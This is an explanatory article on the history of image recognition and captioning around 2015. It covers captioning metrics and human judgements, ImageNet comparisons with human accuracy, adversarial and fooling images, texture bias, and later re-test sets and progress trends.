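A program that mentions only the frisbee gets 0.8, because "frisbee" is rarer and more specific to this picture. CIDEr averages these similarities over all the human captions and over sequences of one to four words. The version used for COCO also penalises differences in length and multiplies the result by ten. Researchers still used CIDEr in 2026, for example to score descriptions of traffic in *Vision-Based Natural Language Scene Understanding for Autonomous Driving* (2026).

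### Programs that outscored people

To find out how well people do on these measures, Chen and colleagues collected one extra human caption for each COCO test picture and scored it as if a program had written it. Vinyals and colleagues set these scores beside those of Google's program:

| Captions | BLEU-4 | CIDEr (× 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Google's original program | 27.7 | 85.5 |
| Google's program after tuning for the 2015 contest | 32.1 | 99.8 |
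| People | 21.7 | 85.4 |

Google's figures come from a development set, not the test pictures, but this doesn't explain the gap. Its contest entry had a BLEU-4 score of 30.9 on the test pictures.

This is probably because both scores favour conventional wording. Training pushes a network towards the words people use most often for similar pictures. A person writes one of many good captions and may include a detail that nobody else mentions. One COCO caption, for instance, describes a batter who "readies to swing at the pitch while the umpire looks on". A program that wrote "a baseball player holding a bat" could easily share more phrases with the other captions than that caption does.

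Comparing against more human captions should reduce this problem, and people's BLEU-4 score rose to 47.1 when each picture had 40 captions instead of five. But the programs' scores rose too. *Exploring Nearest Neighbor Approaches for Image Captioning* (Devlin, Gupta and colleagues, 2015) lists a score of 56.7 for Microsoft's program on the same test, up from 29.1 with five captions.

Human raters gave a very different result. Vinyals and colleagues asked two Mechanical Turk workers to rate each caption as 1 (unrelated to the picture), 2 (somewhat related), 3 (minor errors) or 4 (no errors). The original program averaged 2.72 on 1,000 COCO pictures and 2.37 on Flickr8K, where human captions averaged 3.89. The two workers agreed only about 65% of the time, which makes single ratings unreliable but can hardly explain a difference of 1.5 points between averages.

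### The 2015 COCO contest

In spring 2015, COCO's organisers held a captioning contest with human judges. *SPICE* (Anderson, Fernando and colleagues, 2016) describes how they judged 17 sets of captions for the same 1,000 pictures: 15 from the entrants, one from people and one chosen at random. Three people answered each of five questions about every caption, giving 255,000 answers in total.

Two of the questions decided the contest. One was whether the caption was at least as good as one a person had written. The other was whether it passed a Turing test, meaning that the judge took it for a human caption. These are the five best entries:

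| Captions | At least as good as a person's | Passed as human | Correctness (1–5) | Detail (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 27.3% | 31.7% | 4.11 | 2.74 |
| Microsoft | 26.8% | 32.2% | 4.14 | 2.66 |
| Microsoft, second team | 25.0% | 30.1% | 4.15 | 2.57 |
| Montreal and Toronto | 26.2% | 27.2% | 3.93 | 2.83 |
| Berkeley | 24.6% | 26.8% | 3.92 | 2.79 |
| People | 63.8% | 67.5% | 4.84 | 3.43 |

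Google led on the first question and Microsoft on the second, and the organisers declared a tie (Linn, 2015, *Microsoft researchers tie for best image captioning technology*). Judges often preferred one person's caption to another's, so 100% was not a realistic target, as the human row shows. Google's 27.3% is a little over two-fifths of the human rate.

The programs came closer to people on correctness than on the two main questions, perhaps partly because a vague caption is rarely wrong. Of the five teams, Microsoft's second team scored highest on correctness and lowest on detail, while the Montreal and Toronto team scored highest on detail and lower on correctness.

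Anderson and colleagues also checked how well the automatic scores agreed with the judges. Across the 15 entries and the human captions, the correlation with the judges' answers to the first question was 0.05 for BLEU-4 and 0.43 for CIDEr, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 means no linear relation. The human captions were only one of the 16 points, but they had by far the best ratings and ranked 13th on BLEU-4, so they probably account for much of the mismatch. BLEU may therefore still have been useful for comparing programs with each other, but a program that scored higher than people had not necessarily written better captions.

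The same paper gives an example of how shared phrases mislead. "A young girl standing on top of a tennis court" and "A giraffe standing on top of a green field" share five consecutive words but describe very different pictures. Anderson and colleagues propose an alternative, SPICE, which breaks a caption into simple statements, such as "there is a girl" and "the girl is young", and counts how many match. Its correlation with the judges' answers was 0.88.

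SPICE can also score one type of statement at a time. For statements about number, human captions scored 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1, Microsoft's entry scored 0.033, Google's scored 0.005, and several entries scored zero. But for colours, Microsoft's 0.063 and Google's 0.060 were slightly above the human 0.055. The contest entry based on Stanford's program, which FastML had tried, scored 0.000 for numbers and 0.013 for colours. The blog's complaint was fair for that program, but by this measure the best programs of mid-2015 used colour words about as well as people did.

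### Where Google's gain came from

Google's program improved a lot between its first version and the contest, without any change to its basic design. Vinyals and colleagues attribute the gain to five changes:

| Change | Gain in BLEU-4 |
|---|---|
| A newer image network, with batch normalisation | 2 |
| A beam of 3 unfinished sentences instead of 20 | 2 |
| Training on some of the program's own words | 1.5 |
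| An ensemble of 15 networks | 1.5 |
| Fine-tuning the image network on captions | 1 |

These gains add up to the eight points that Vinyals and colleagues claim, but their score on the development set rose by only 4.4 points, from 27.7 to 32.1. They don't explain the difference. The version that scored 27.7 may already have included some of the changes, and gains measured one at a time often overlap.

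In the first version, fine-tuning the image network had made the captions worse. The LSTM, the recurrent network that writes the sentence, starts with random weights, and its early error signals damaged the image network. For the contest, the team first trained the LSTM alone for 500,000 steps, then trained both networks together for another 100,000. The whole training took more than three weeks on one graphics card. Training them together allowed the image network to learn to pass on information such as colour, which had helped little in naming ImageNet's categories. For one picture, the original program wrote "A train that is sitting on the tracks" and the contest version wrote "A blue and yellow train traveling down train tracks".

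Training on its own words helped the LSTM because it had previously learned to continue only from correct words, but when captioning a new picture it has to continue from its own, including its mistakes. During training, the team gradually replaced more of the correct words with the LSTM's own, so that it learned to continue from those too.

It was surprising that the smaller beam worked better. A wider search finds sentences to which the network assigns a higher probability, so it should help if probability is a good guide to quality. Vinyals and colleagues concluded that either the network had overfitted or probability was the wrong goal. They had evidence of overfitting, since 80% of the program's captions were exact copies of training sentences with a beam of 20, compared with 60% with a beam of 3.

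### Copying captions from similar pictures

A program that mostly repeats old captions might do just as well without composing new ones. Devlin, Cheng and colleagues tested this at Microsoft in *Language Models for Image Captioning* (2015). They gave several programs the same 16-layer VGG image network, fine-tuned on COCO, and compared the results on 20,244 pictures that the programs had not trained on.

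One program could only copy captions from its training pictures. For each new picture, it found the 90 training pictures with the most similar features and collected their 450 captions. It scored each caption by how many word sequences it shared with the 125 captions closest to it, so that odd captions had no influence, and chose the one with the highest score. Copying a random caption from the most similar picture gave a BLEU score of only 11.2. Choosing by consensus worked better because it avoided details that applied to just one of the pictures. "A red car" is a better caption than "a car" if the car is red but a worse one if the car is blue, so the program tended to choose "a red car" only when most of the similar pictures showed one.

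The other three programs were a recurrent network much like Google's and Stanford's, Microsoft's own pipeline, which used word detectors and a separate language model, and a combination of the network and the pipeline. In the table, "familiar" pictures are the 20% most like the training set, and "unfamiliar" pictures are the 20% least like it.

| Captions | BLEU | Already in training set | BLEU, familiar | BLEU, unfamiliar | At least as good as a person's |
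|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 26.0 | 100% | 33.2 | 18.4 | 27.6% |
| Recurrent network | 25.7 | 60.3% | 32.0 | 18.8 | 29.0% |
| Microsoft's pipeline | 25.7 | 30.0% | 29.9 | 20.9 | 34.0% |
| Pipeline and network combined | 27.3 | 61.3% | 32.0 | 21.7 | 34.2% |
| People | – | 4.8% | – | – | – |

Copying did slightly better than the recurrent network on BLEU. On COCO's official test, a version of it tuned for CIDEr came second or third among the automatic programs on most measures. The network's captions were also repetitive. It produced only about 6,700 different sentences for the 20,244 pictures, whereas 99.4% of the human captions were unique. For a plate with a sandwich and a cup of coffee, it wrote "a close up of a plate of food", which would fit many other photographs.

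COCO was part of the problem. Its creators had searched for pictures that contained objects from just 80 categories, so most test pictures closely resembled some in the training set, and a stock sentence was often correct. The drop in BLEU from 32.0 to 18.8 on unfamiliar pictures suggests that the network depended on this resemblance. BLEU might fall on unusual pictures anyway, since people may describe them in more varied ways, but the pipeline's score fell less.

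Captions had still improved since the copying programs of 2011, but much of the improvement probably came from better recognition of the picture, not from better writing. The copying method that Devlin and colleagues tested relied on a modern image network. When they searched for similar pictures with GIST, a hand-designed summary of a whole picture, the BLEU score was 9.0. It was 22.3 with a VGG network trained only on ImageNet and 26.0 after fine-tuning on captions.

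There is also some evidence for composing new sentences. Judges compared each program's captions with human ones for 1,000 pictures and rated the network's slightly above the copied ones, 29.0% to 27.6%, but with so few pictures, chance could easily produce a gap that small. Microsoft's pipeline beat the network by five points, which is stronger evidence. The two had the same BLEU score, but the pipeline repeated training captions half as often and did better on unfamiliar pictures. Devlin and colleagues think these differences are why judges preferred it. Combining the two raised BLEU by 1.6 points but barely changed the ratings.

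Several of the researchers had helped to build the pipeline, and they may have tuned it more thoroughly than the network. In the COCO contest, Google's well-tuned recurrent network did as well with the judges as Microsoft's pipeline. Each design also had its own typical mistakes. The pipeline's language model used only the last few words, which is probably why it wrote phrases with a stray "it", such as "a slice of pizza sitting on top of it". The network had no explicit record of what it had already mentioned and sometimes repeated itself, as in "a bedroom with a bed and a bed".

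### Objects that were not in the picture

Programs of this generation also named things that were not in the picture, an error researchers call hallucination. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) used a measure called CHAIR to find how often this happened. CHAIR checks a caption for the names of COCO's 80 object categories and their synonyms, such as "player" for "person". An object counts as invented if workers did not outline it in the picture and no human caption mentions it.

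Between 7.4% and 17.7% of captions contained at least one invented object, depending on the program. Berkeley's design from the 2015 contest, which receives the picture's features at every word, had the highest rate, 17.7%. A design that receives them only once, like Google's, had 15.4%, and one close to the original attention model had 10.8%. Rohrbach and colleagues ran all three with a 101-layer ResNet, which was better than the image networks of early 2015, so the original programs' captions may have contained more invented objects.

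Most of the benefit of attention seems to have come from the grid of local features it uses. In one experiment, 10.8% of the captions from a program with attention mentioned objects that weren't in the picture. Averaging the grid evenly, instead of giving some parts more weight, raised the share to 14.2%, and replacing the grid with a single summary of the picture raised it to 25.7%.

The most commonly invented object was a dining table, often after the word "sitting". The word "kitchen" often led to a sink that was not there, and a program that had invented a dog might then invent a frisbee. To find out whether such errors came from which words usually appear together, Rohrbach and colleagues trained one model to predict the next word from the previous words alone and another to predict objects from the picture alone. For a plate of broccoli, a captioning program added a fork, which the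 language model had ranked first and the image model had not predicted. In general, the programs that invented the most objects made errors closer to the language model's predictions.

The usual scores often didn't reflect these errors. For a picture of a woman talking on a phone, a caption with an invented bench scored 0.87 on CIDEr, while one without the bench scored 0.54. Researchers trained some 2018 programs directly for a high CIDEr score. In one program, this raised CIDEr from 107.6 to 117.2 but also raised the share of captions with an invented object from 8.4% to 13.6%. Such errors matter most to blind users, who can't check the picture, and many of them prefer a correct caption to a complete one. Researchers later applied CHAIR to newer models, as in *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026).

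### What counted as describing a picture

Chen and colleagues gave COCO's caption writers the narrow task of describing the important parts of a scene in a sentence of at least eight words. They told the writers to leave out unimportant details, people's names, anything a person might be saying, and what might have happened earlier or might happen next. A good caption for the dog and the frisbee therefore did not have to include who had thrown the frisbee or whether the dog would catch it.

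In 2015, "describing an image" meant writing one short sentence that named the main things in an everyday photograph and a plausible relation between them. Judges considered the best programs' sentences as good as a person's for about a quarter of COCO's pictures. The programs were most reliable on pictures that resembled ones people had already captioned, and they could barely count objects.

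## Whether machines had matched human recognition

In February 2015 a Microsoft team reported a top-5 error of 4.94% on ImageNet and put "Surpassing Human-Level Performance" in the title of its paper. The human level was the 5.1% error of one person, Andrej Karpathy, on 1,500 pictures.

### Where the 5.1% came from

When GoogLeNet won the contest in 2014 with an error of 6.7%, Karpathy, who shared an office at Stanford with the organisers, wanted to know how well people would do. People would not necessarily score 100%, even though people had supplied the labels. The workers who built ImageNet had answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether a picture showed a Border terrier, as Karpathy (2014) explains in *What I learned from competing against a ConvNet on ImageNet*. A contestant has to choose from 1,000 categories, many of them unfamiliar to most people.

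Karpathy built a web page that displayed a test picture beside the names of all 1,000 categories, each with 13 example photographs. Related categories were next to each other, and users could search by name. Even colleagues who had worked on the contest found the task extremely hard. Karpathy then used GoogLeNet's predictions to shorten the list to about 100 categories, but people still overlooked the right one and made errors on up to 13–15% of pictures. He eventually trained himself, practising on 500 pictures and then labelling 1,500 more at about one a minute, although a picture of a dog or a monkey could take several minutes.

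A second annotator practised less and did much worse, as Russakovsky and colleagues report:

| | Karpathy | Second annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Practice pictures | 500 | 100 |
| Test pictures | 1,500 | 258 |
| Top-5 error | 5.1% | 12.0% |
| GoogLeNet's top-5 error on the same pictures | 6.8% | 5.8% |

The "human level" could have been 12% if the organisers had relied on the other annotator. Five people with no practice, who tried Karpathy's web page for AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), had errors between 11% and 26%, with a median of 19%. They were not a random sample, and they could take as long as they liked.

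Karpathy made the same argument in February 2015, after several networks had beaten him. "Human accuracy is not a point", he wrote, because people can lower their error rate with more effort and expertise. He guessed that a group of very dedicated experts might get down to 3%, and that 2% was an optimistic limit.

### Different mistakes

Karpathy got 76 of the 1,500 pictures wrong and GoogLeNet got 102 wrong, but only 30 pictures defeated both. Russakovsky and colleagues went through the errors and sorted them by cause:

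| Cause | Karpathy's errors | GoogLeNet's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Similar breeds or species | 28 | 7 |
| Not knowing that the category was on the list | 18 | – |
| Too few example pictures of the category | 4 | – |
| Several listed objects in one picture | 12 | 24 |
| Small or thin object | 0 | 22 |
| Photo filter that distorts colour or contrast | 0 | 13 |
| Drawing, toy, statue or other representation | 0 | 6 |
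| Wrong label in the contest's data | about 5 | about 5 |

The contest had more than 120 categories of dog, and most people cannot tell a Kelpie from similar breeds. The 13 examples did not always help, because if they all showed black Kelpies, an annotator might rule out a brown one.

GoogLeNet had trouble recognizing an ant on a flower stem and sunglasses on a standing person. It also failed on a computer-drawn scorpion and the shadow of a child on a swing. A person can work out that a few barely visible feathers near someone's hand belong to a quill, because people know how others hold quills.

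The first three causes account for 50 of Karpathy's 76 errors, and all three are gaps in his knowledge of the categories. Without those 50 errors, his error rate would have been 26/1,500, or 1.7%. GoogLeNet made 41 errors involving small objects, filters or representations, none of which caused Karpathy any errors. The table is therefore a better guide to how well people see than the 5.1% figure.

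### The 4.94% of February 2015

The Microsoft ensemble's lead over Karpathy was 0.16 percentage points. A sample of 1,500 pictures is too small to establish such a difference. The margin of error for Karpathy's score, at the usual 95% level, is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.051 \times 0.949}{1{,}500}} \approx 0.011$$

or 1.1 points, so his error on the full test set could easily have been anywhere from 4.0% to 6.2%. The February result was in effect a tie. ResNet's 3.57% in December was below this range, so by the end of 2015 a program had almost certainly beaten Karpathy on this test.

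Kaiming He and colleagues wrote that their result did not show machine vision to be better than human vision in general, and that on everyday categories, such as the 20 in PASCAL VOC, machines still made obvious errors in cases that were trivial for people. Their network did badly on pictures that required some understanding of the scene. For one picture labelled "spotlight", its five guesses were a stage, a microphone and three stringed instruments.

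Eckel's announcement for Microsoft, *Microsoft Researchers’ Algorithm Sets ImageNet Challenge Milestone*, repeated the caveat. Jian Sun, one of the developers, said in it that people could easily tell a sheep from a cow, while computers were not perfect at this but were better at telling breeds of sheep apart.

### Adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues had already found a much stranger kind of error in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They could make AlexNet misclassify any picture they tried by changing it so slightly that a person would hardly notice. They called the altered pictures adversarial examples.

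In a reversal of normal training, Szegedy and colleagues held the weights fixed and searched for a small change *r* to the pixels of a picture *x* that minimised

$$c\,|r| + L(x + r,\ \text{"ostrich"})$$

The first term penalises large changes. The second is the usual training loss, with "ostrich" treated as the correct answer. The constant *c* sets the balance between them. In their published examples, picked at random, AlexNet labelled every altered picture an ostrich. The average change was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, or less than two of the 255 steps in a pixel's brightness.

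Random changes do far less harm. On handwritten digits, adversarial changes of about 0.06 reduced a network's accuracy to zero, while random noise 16 times as strong left it at 51%. People could hardly read the noisy digits. Some adversarial changes also fooled networks with a different number of layers, or networks trained on entirely different pictures. Of the examples made for one digit network, 7% to 20% also fooled a similar one, so someone could attack a network without knowing its weights.

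### The linear explanation

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that the cause is simple arithmetic. Take a classifier with a single weighted sum, which answers "dog" if the sum is positive and "cat" if it is negative. Suppose a picture has four pixels, and the weights are 0.01 and −0.01 in turn:

$$0.01 \cdot 120 - 0.01 \cdot 80 + 0.01 \cdot 60 - 0.01 \cdot 98 = 0.02$$

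The answer is "dog". Now lower each pixel with a positive weight by 1 and raise each pixel with a negative weight by 1:

$$0.01 \cdot 119 - 0.01 \cdot 81 + 0.01 \cdot 59 - 0.01 \cdot 99 = -0.02$$

The answer is now "cat". Each pixel moved the sum by only 0.01, but all four moved it in the same direction. In general, if every one of *n* inputs changes by *ε* and the weights have an average size of *m*, the sum can change by

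$$\varepsilon \, m \, n$$

In the example this is 1 × 0.01 × 4 = 0.04, which matters only because the picture was close to the border. But a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, so with weights of the same size, changing each input by 1 moves the sum by 1,505, enough to overturn a confident answer. If the changes have random signs, most cancel out, and the sum typically moves by only about 0.01 × √150,528 ≈ 4. This would explain why random noise is so much less harmful.

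A deep network is not a single weighted sum. But its ReLUs pass positive numbers on unchanged, so for small changes to the input it behaves much like one. Goodfellow and colleagues used this to make adversarial examples in one step:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\!\left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial x}\right)$$

Backpropagation computes the slope of the loss for each pixel, and the program moves every pixel by *ε* in the direction that raises the loss. In the best-known example, reprinted in the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017), GoogLeNet classified a panda as a gibbon after a change about as small as an ordinary image file can store. Another classifier used one weighted sum to tell the digits 3 and 7 apart, and its error rose from 1.6% to 99% when each pixel could change by a quarter of its range. People can still read the digits easily after such a change. Karpathy (2015) also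 fooled linear classifiers in *Breaking Linear Classifiers on ImageNet*, so the weakness isn't limited to convolutional networks.

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, found the formal argument for this explanation unconvincing. They showed that some linear classifiers do not have the problem, and that adversarial examples for the others look different from those for deep networks. The changes may also be more meaningful than they appear. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) averaged the changes computed for many different networks and found shapes that people could recognise, including a frog. The linear argument probably explains why tiny changes can add up, but not everything about which changes work.

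One defence is to include adversarial examples in the training data. When Goodfellow and colleagues did this with a digit network, its error on such examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, but it was still 81.4% confident on average when it was wrong. Training with random noise hardly helped. Researchers have since published many other defences, but the problem remained in February 2026, when *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* argued that most convolutional networks have this weakness.

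### Meaningless patterns with confident labels

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) looked for the opposite kind of error, in which a network confidently labels a picture that shows nothing recognisable.

They produced such pictures with an evolutionary algorithm. The program keeps the best picture so far for each of the 1,000 categories. It repeatedly picks one, alters it at random and runs the result through AlexNet. If AlexNet gives the new picture a higher probability for any category than it gave that category's current best, the new picture replaces the old one.

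In one version the program changed pixels individually, so the pictures looked like television static. After 20,000 rounds of breeding, AlexNet's median confidence was only 21.6%, but for 45 categories it was at least 99%. In another version a formula computed each pixel's colour from its position, which produced symmetrical, repeating patterns. After 5,000 rounds the median confidence was 88.1%, about the same as for real photographs.

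Many of these patterns make some sense to a person who knows the label. The "baseball" has red stitching on white, the "starfish" has orange on blue, and the "remote control" is a grid of buttons. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a picture only needs the features that set a category apart from the others, not the rest of the object. When they removed some of the repeated elements, the confidence often fell slightly, so the extra copies had counted as more evidence. Softmax also contributes to the problem, because it divides all the probability among the 1,000 categories, with no option for "none of these".

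Nguyen and colleagues tried adding such a category to a digit network and training it on the patterns. The new network learned to reject them, but the algorithm soon produced others that fooled it, even after many rounds of retraining. Nobody would come across these pictures by accident, but they show that 99% confidence on a photograph is not evidence that a network has found a whole object.

### The leopard-print sofa and texture

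In 2015, a blogger gave a photograph of a leopard-print sofa to a public copy of AlexNet, which classified it as a jaguar. Several commercial services also failed, at least when the picture was turned on its side.

The blogger's explanation was that ImageNet has separate categories for leopards, jaguars and cheetahs, whose spots differ. A leopard's outline changes with every pose, but its spots look much the same in every photograph. Training therefore favours filters that respond to spots, and spotted sofas are too rare to correct this.

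One sofa does not prove much, but Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested the idea properly. They made 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one object with the surface of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People saw each picture for 0.3 seconds, followed by a flash of noise to limit further processing, and then chose one of 16 categories. The researchers ran the same pictures through four networks. Counting only the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, the share that matched the shape was:

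| | Answers by shape |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet, 50 layers | 22.1% |
| VGG, 16 layers | 17.2% |

The three later networks were more accurate than AlexNet on ImageNet, but they relied more on texture. For the cat with elephant skin, the ResNet's top answer was "Indian elephant".

Many ImageNet pictures can be classified largely by texture. A modified ResNet that could only use patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to show most objects' shapes, had the right category among its five guesses for 70% of the pictures. Contest entries also did better on objects with some texture. Russakovsky and colleagues took the best result of any entry for each category and, after adjusting for object size, found an accuracy of 90.5% for objects without texture and 94.6% for those with a little.

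Geirhos and colleagues then repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the category. A ResNet trained on these pictures chose the shape 81% of the time. The network's design had not changed, so its earlier reliance on texture had come mostly from the training pictures. Training on both the original and the repainted pictures, then fine-tuning on the originals, slightly improved accuracy on ordinary pictures and raised the detection score on PASCAL VOC from 70.7 to 75.1.

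Recent work mostly confirms the preference for texture but questions how researchers measure it. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (October 2026) found that standard networks still relied mainly on texture and that guiding training with language shifted them towards shape. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) reports a similar shift from training modelled on how human vision develops.

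*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) points out that in the original test the misleading texture also covers the background. Removing it from the background raised scores about as much as training on repainted pictures did, although it should make no difference if the test measures how well a network uses shape. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) adds that the repainting sometimes carries over outlines from the texture picture, so a "texture" answer may partly reflect shape. The 22% for ResNet is therefore not a precise measure, but these flaws alone seem unlikely to explain a gap of more than 70 points between ResNet and people.

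### The Google Photos labels

In June 2015 Jacky Alciné, a Black software developer in New York, discovered that Google Photos had labelled pictures of him and a friend "gorillas". Google apologised and removed the label to avoid repeating the mistake. When Wired tested the service in 2018, searches for gorillas, chimpanzees and monkeys found nothing, even among photographs of those animals. The New York Times got the same result for gorillas in 2023.

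A plausible cause is that the training pictures included too few dark-skinned people, but nobody outside Google could check this. Top-5 error would count the mistake the same as confusing two terriers. A service could have a lower error rate than Karpathy and still make mistakes that no careful person would, and with millions of users even very rare mistakes will occur.

### A new test set

Altered pictures and pictures of odd sofas are unlike most people's photographs. A simpler test is whether networks do as well on new, ordinary pictures as on the old ones. By 2018 researchers had used the same 50,000 validation pictures for years to choose between designs, so they might have unintentionally tuned their networks to those pictures.

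Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, repeated the way ImageNet's creators had built the set. They took pictures from Flickr, uploaded in about the same years, and had Mechanical Turk workers check them with nearly the same instructions. From the accepted pictures they chose 10,000, ten for each category. Every network they tested did worse on the new pictures:

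| Network | Top-1 accuracy, old pictures | Top-1 accuracy, new pictures |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% |
| VGG, 19 layers | 74.2% | 61.9% |
| ResNet, 152 layers | 78.3% | 67.0% |
| Best network tested | 82.9% | 72.2% |

The best network's top-5 accuracy fell from 96% to 90%, a drop equal to about five years of progress. With 10,000 pictures, chance could shift the result by only about one percentage point either way.

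Tuning to the old pictures does not seem to be the reason. The networks ranked almost the same on the new pictures, and each point gained on the old ones came with a gain of about 1.1 points on the new ones. If tuning were the reason, later networks should have lost more than earlier ones, because their designers had had more time to tune. The progress since AlexNet was real, although the scores were too high.

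Recht and colleagues think that the new pictures were slightly harder. To test how much this matters, they made three versions of the set from the same pool, all with correct labels. They varied only how many workers, on average, had agreed that a picture showed its category:

| Average agreement | Change in top-1 accuracy from the old pictures |
|---|---|
| 73% | −11.8 points |
| 85% | −3.2 points |
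| 93% | +2.1 points |

The gap between the first and last versions is about as large as the gap between the weakest and strongest networks Recht and colleagues tested, excluding AlexNet and networks of similar accuracy. But the old pictures had an average agreement of 71%, no higher than the first version's, so agreement alone does not explain the drop. Recht and colleagues could not say what made the new pictures harder. Still, an error of 4.94% or 5.1% clearly depends a lot on how the photographs were chosen.

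### Better labels and a new human comparison

The labels were a problem as well, since workers had only confirmed that a suggested object was in the picture. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2020) found that this procedure built biases into the data, and that the best networks exploited them. If a picture shows a desk with a monitor and a keyboard, for example, a network may learn which of the three is usually the label in ImageNet. This raises its score, but a person who gives another correct answer is marked wrong.

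*Are we done with ImageNet?* describes a more careful relabelling of the validation pictures. Recent networks showed much smaller gains on the new labels than on the old ones, and some networks' answers agreed with the new labels more often than the original labels did. A higher score on the old labels had therefore become weak evidence of better recognition.

Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, dealt with most of these problems in a year-long study. They trained five people rather than one. The labellers first recorded every category that applied to each of 40,000 pictures from the old and new test sets, so a correct answer no longer counted as an error when ImageNet's label named a different object. The researchers then compared people with a wide range of networks on all 1,000 categories.

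Only the latest networks of 2020 matched the best of the five people. On the 590 categories of objects, as opposed to living things, people were ahead of the best network by 4 points on the old pictures and about 10 on the new ones. The networks must therefore have made up the difference on animals and plants, which fits Karpathy's trouble with dogs in 2014. People were as accurate on the new pictures as on the old ones, while every network did worse on the new ones.

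Machines did reach human level in 2015 on the original contest. ResNet's ensemble made fewer errors than a well-practised person who had five guesses per picture, though much of its advantage came from distinguishing breeds and keeping track of every category. In a later comparison with fairer labels and five people, networks did not match human accuracy until 2020, and they still did worse on ordinary objects. That comparison includes no models after 2020, so it doesn't show how the much stronger models of 2026 would do against the same five people.

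## How fast recognition improved, and why

The winning top-5 error in the ImageNet contest fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 2.25% in 2017, the contest's last year. Whether progress sped up or slowed down depends on the scale used to measure it. The table shows each year's improvement measured in three ways, and covers only entries trained on the contest's own data.

| Year | Top-5 error | Fall in percentage points | Halvings of the error | Pictures per mistake |
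|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | – | – | 3.5 |
| 2011 | 25.8% | 2.4 | 0.13 | 3.9 |
| 2012 | 16.4% | 9.4 | 0.65 | 6.1 |
| 2013 | 11.7% | 4.7 | 0.49 | 8.5 |
| 2014 | 6.7% | 5.0 | 0.80 | 14.9 |
| 2015 | 3.57% | 3.1 | 0.91 | 28.0 |
| 2016 | 2.99% | 0.6 | 0.26 | 33.4 |
| 2017 | 2.25% | 0.7 | 0.41 | 44.4 |

The number of halvings is the base-2 logarithm of the old error divided by the new one. For 2015 it is

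$$\log_2 \frac{6.7}{3.57} = \log_2 1.88 = 0.91$$

Measured in percentage points, the error rate fell most in 2012, by almost twice as much as in the next-best year. Measured in halvings, it fell further in both 2014 and 2015 than in 2012. The number of pictures per mistake rose by only 2.2 in 2012, less than in any later year. Ensembles do not explain this pattern, because the single networks behind the winning entries of 2012 to 2015 also improved in growing steps, of 0.54, 0.66 and 0.81 halvings.

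### Choosing a scale

Percentage points are the natural measure for someone who has to correct the mistakes. For every 1,000 photographs, the 2012 improvement saves 94 corrections and the 2015 improvement saves 31. But percentage points are a poor measure of how hard an improvement is to achieve. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) compares a rise in accuracy from 89% to 94% with one from 94.99% to 99.99%. Both are five points, but the first removes less than half of the errors and the second removes all but one in 500.

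Counting halvings of the error also has a weakness, because it assumes that the error can keep falling towards zero. One blogger who compared progress across several AI tasks first wrote that image recognition was levelling off, then withdrew the claim. Raw gains must shrink as accuracy approaches 100%. On a logarithmic scale, progress from 2010 to 2016 looked roughly linear, apart from a jump in 2012.

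The correction holds for the years up to 2015. From 2012 to 2015 the error halved 0.73 times a year on average, and the pace was rising. From 2015 to 2017 it halved only 0.33 times a year, so progress did slow, even on the logarithmic scale. The slowdown may be due more to the test than to the networks. Some pictures contain several listed objects and a few have wrong labels, so part of the error is probably unavoidable. If that part were 1.5 percentage points, the avoidable error would have been 2.07% in 2015, 1.49% in 2016 and 0.75% in 2017, which is a full halving in the last year. Nobody has measured the unavoidable part precisely enough to know whether it explains the slowdown.

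Lewis makes a broader version of this complaint in *General capability* (2026). To call a step in AI large or small, we need a scale on which one more unit always means the same improvement, as one more degree Celsius always means the same increase in temperature. Lewis argues that no such scale exists for AI capability. But the errors on ImageNet are not in doubt, so a reader can check any claim about speed on several scales.

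### Whether 2012 was a break

AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* estimates how many years of earlier progress AlexNet's result represented. The best error rate fell by 2.4 points between 2010 and 2011. At that rate, the 9.4-point drop in 2012 would have taken 3.9 years. Subtracting the one year that had actually passed leaves a jump of about three years. The same calculation gives a jump of four years if progress is measured in halvings of the error rate, and six if it is measured in pictures per mistake. AI Impacts was looking for discontinuities of more than ten years, and AlexNet was not one by that standard.

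The "earlier trend" is a single step between two contests, and AI Impacts acknowledges that this leaves the shape of the curve before AlexNet entirely ambiguous. We can test how much this matters by shifting the 2011 error by one point in either direction, a modest change given that the organisers had replaced 321 of the 1,000 categories that year.

| Assumed error in 2011 | Jump in years, by points | By halvings | By pictures per mistake |
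|---|---|---|---|
| 24.8% | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| 25.8% (actual) | 2.9 | 4.1 | 5.7 |
| 26.8% | 6.4 | 8.6 | 11.8 |

One point is enough to move the estimate from about a year and a half to almost twelve, past the ten-year threshold.

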